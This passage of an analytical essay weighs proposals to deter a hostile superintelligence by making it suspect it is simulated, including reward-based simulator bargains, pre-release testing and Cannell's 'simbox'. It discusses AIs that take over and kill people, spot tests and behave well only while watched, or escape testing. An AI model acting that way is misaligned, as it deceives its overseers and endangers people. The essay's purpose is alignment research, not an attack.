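Matolcsi replies that the survivors could even come from a history that diverged from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilization similar enough to have the same idea. Soares agrees that the odds improve over decades, since small chance events change which people are born. But more distant survivors would have far more failed civilizations to rescue and less reason to pick ours. Matolcsi also argues that if chance events over the next few years could hardly affect the outcome, neither could Soares's work, and he might do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares answers that people should still act when they don't know which way the outcome is determined, and says that 75 was never his estimate.

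Soares also points out that the survivors would have to guess what the AI wanted, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. This is a problem for a bargain between AIs that can only imagine each other, but in Matolcsi's plan the simulators can study the AI directly.

The survivors might not keep the promise. Soares suspects they would find better uses for the planets. A commenter adds that nobody alive now can bind people who may live millions of years later and no longer fear AI. Matolcsi compares the promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his adult income on action figures, which most adults could easily keep. The plan also doesn't need everyone's support, because a small group could carry it out with its own resources, as long as the civilization let people use their resources as they liked.

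Another commenter suggests that a victorious AI could run counter-simulations, so that its younger self would think it was probably in one of those and ignore the human simulators. However, counter-simulations that offer no rewards would not change a paperclip maker's decision. It compares the ten planets it could win in a human-run simulation with the one planet it could lose in the real world, and the extra simulations don't change how likely it is to be in the first situation relative to the second. To change the decision, the victorious AI would have to offer rewards for harming people. Matolcsi thinks humans would offer more, because some of them would give up many planets to save one, while an AI that cared only about the number of paperclips would not.

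Later, while trying to agree on terms for a bet with Matolcsi, Soares conceded part of the argument. He had thought that simulators would waste most of their effort on AIs that never existed in any real branch. He now accepts that a hostile AI should take the offer if it can't tell the simulation from the real world. He still thinks the plan amounts to selling humanity to aliens. The simulators could buy the people from the AI openly, he argues, and most buyers might want something other than our happiness. He expects the resulting future to be strange rather than pleasant.

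*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could easily recognise reality. Reality contains a believable explanation of how the AI came to exist and far more computing power than the AI needs. If the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, people and companies might respond with a billion intelligent trades over the next day, which a small test environment could not fake. This objection is strong against test environments built by today's companies, but weaker against Matolcsi's simulators, who would have the resources of many galaxies and could tamper with the AI's thoughts. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might worry a little about simulators like that, but they see no reason for it to expect them to favour kindness, since it could equally well imagine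 an alien who would be upset if it spared the humans.

If human survivors ran many simulations, kindness would be the better guess for an AI, so the two sides disagree mostly about how many survivors there are and what they would use their resources for. Even if Matolcsi is right about both, the plan is not a reliable defence. An AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward, or it might kill billions of people while taking over because speed mattered more to it than the penalty.

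Matolcsi would also prefer to fill the simulations with actors from outside or human characters who have no experiences. If that worked, these simulations could greatly affect how AIs behaved while adding very few people to the simulated population in Bostrom's argument.

### Testing AI before release

*A Neglected Alignment Strategy*, by a mathematics teacher in Sydney, relies on simulators who have not yet released a superintelligence. It assumes that any civilization able to release one would first test it in extensive simulations. A superintelligence should therefore think it is probably being tested, and that the testers will delete it if it seeks power but let it continue to exist if it behaves well. Since it can't distinguish the test from reality, it should always behave well.

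The assumption is doubtful because a civilization can probably build a superintelligence long before it can simulate a world. A leading AI model runs on a handful of chips, while a billion emulated people would need trillions of chips. A superintelligence built on Earth in the next few years would know that its makers could not have simulated a planet full of people. It might still suspect that older and richer simulators were watching. But then the argument, like Matolcsi's, would depend on particular simulators who can already simulate a world and who care how this AI behaves, rather than on what every civilization would do before releasing AI.

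It also relies on a threat, whereas Matolcsi offers the AI a reward and avoids punishing it. Soares argues that a sensible AI would ignore threats that people make only to influence it, since giving in would encourage more of them.

The same post predicts that more capable AIs will cooperate more in multi-agent experiments. It accepts that its thesis fails if AIs keep getting more deceptive and power-seeking as they become more capable, without also becoming more open. But cooperation in these experiments would be ambiguous evidence, because AI models can already often tell when researchers are testing them. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested may behave differently once it is sure the test is over.

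Much smaller simulations might still be useful. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell proposes raising AGIs in sealed virtual worlds where they know nothing about computers and don't know that they are simulated. Human judges watch their actions and read their thoughts but send no information back. In the last and hardest test, one agent gains magical powers and must choose between dying to bring all the others back to life and give them power, or ruling the world forever at the others' expense.

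Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 high-end chips could run 100 to 1,000 such agents at normal speed or faster, provided they shared most of their memories and skills. That is a twentieth of the hardware needed to emulate one person. The simulation needs so little hardware because its inhabitants are AIs, so nobody can run the full test before building an AGI, though they could run it before releasing one.

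The kind of AGI would also matter. Cannell expects it to resemble a brain and learn from the world it grows up in, but a model trained on the internet already knows about computers and simulations. According to Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), agents in an experiment called Emergence World suspected that they were in a simulation. Developers could train a separate model on censored data and test that one instead, but even if it behaved well, the model they released might not.

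Before AGI, a civilization can test weaker AIs in small environments, as companies do now, or surround them with imitation people. Huxiu reports that MatrAIx, a project begun by Harvard and MIT, has created 8.3 billion AI personas, about one for every living person. Such populations are a poor substitute for human society. The field has no common standard of accuracy, and Aaru, a company that makes forecasts with simulated populations, got the 2024 American election wrong.

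A civilization that could emulate a billion people before it had AGI could test its first AGI much more thoroughly. For example, emulated people could make the trades in a simulated stock market. The AGI would also have more reason to suspect a test, because it would know that its makers could run one. The assumption in *A Neglected Alignment Strategy* is therefore far more plausible for this civilization than for ours. But the test would be slow. Even if the emulations ran as fast as present kinds of chip allow, simulating ten years would take about two years. The civilization would also have to build the AGI in order to test it, and the AGI might escape.

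The people in the test would be at risk too. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* argues that testing in a simulation instead of the real world could reduce the danger to outsiders, reduce participants' suffering or let participants consent. But volunteers who knew about the test might reveal it to the AI. To avoid this, the testers could scan a volunteer before asking for her consent, and run the copy only if she agreed. The copy would then live under an untested superintelligence with no memory of being asked.
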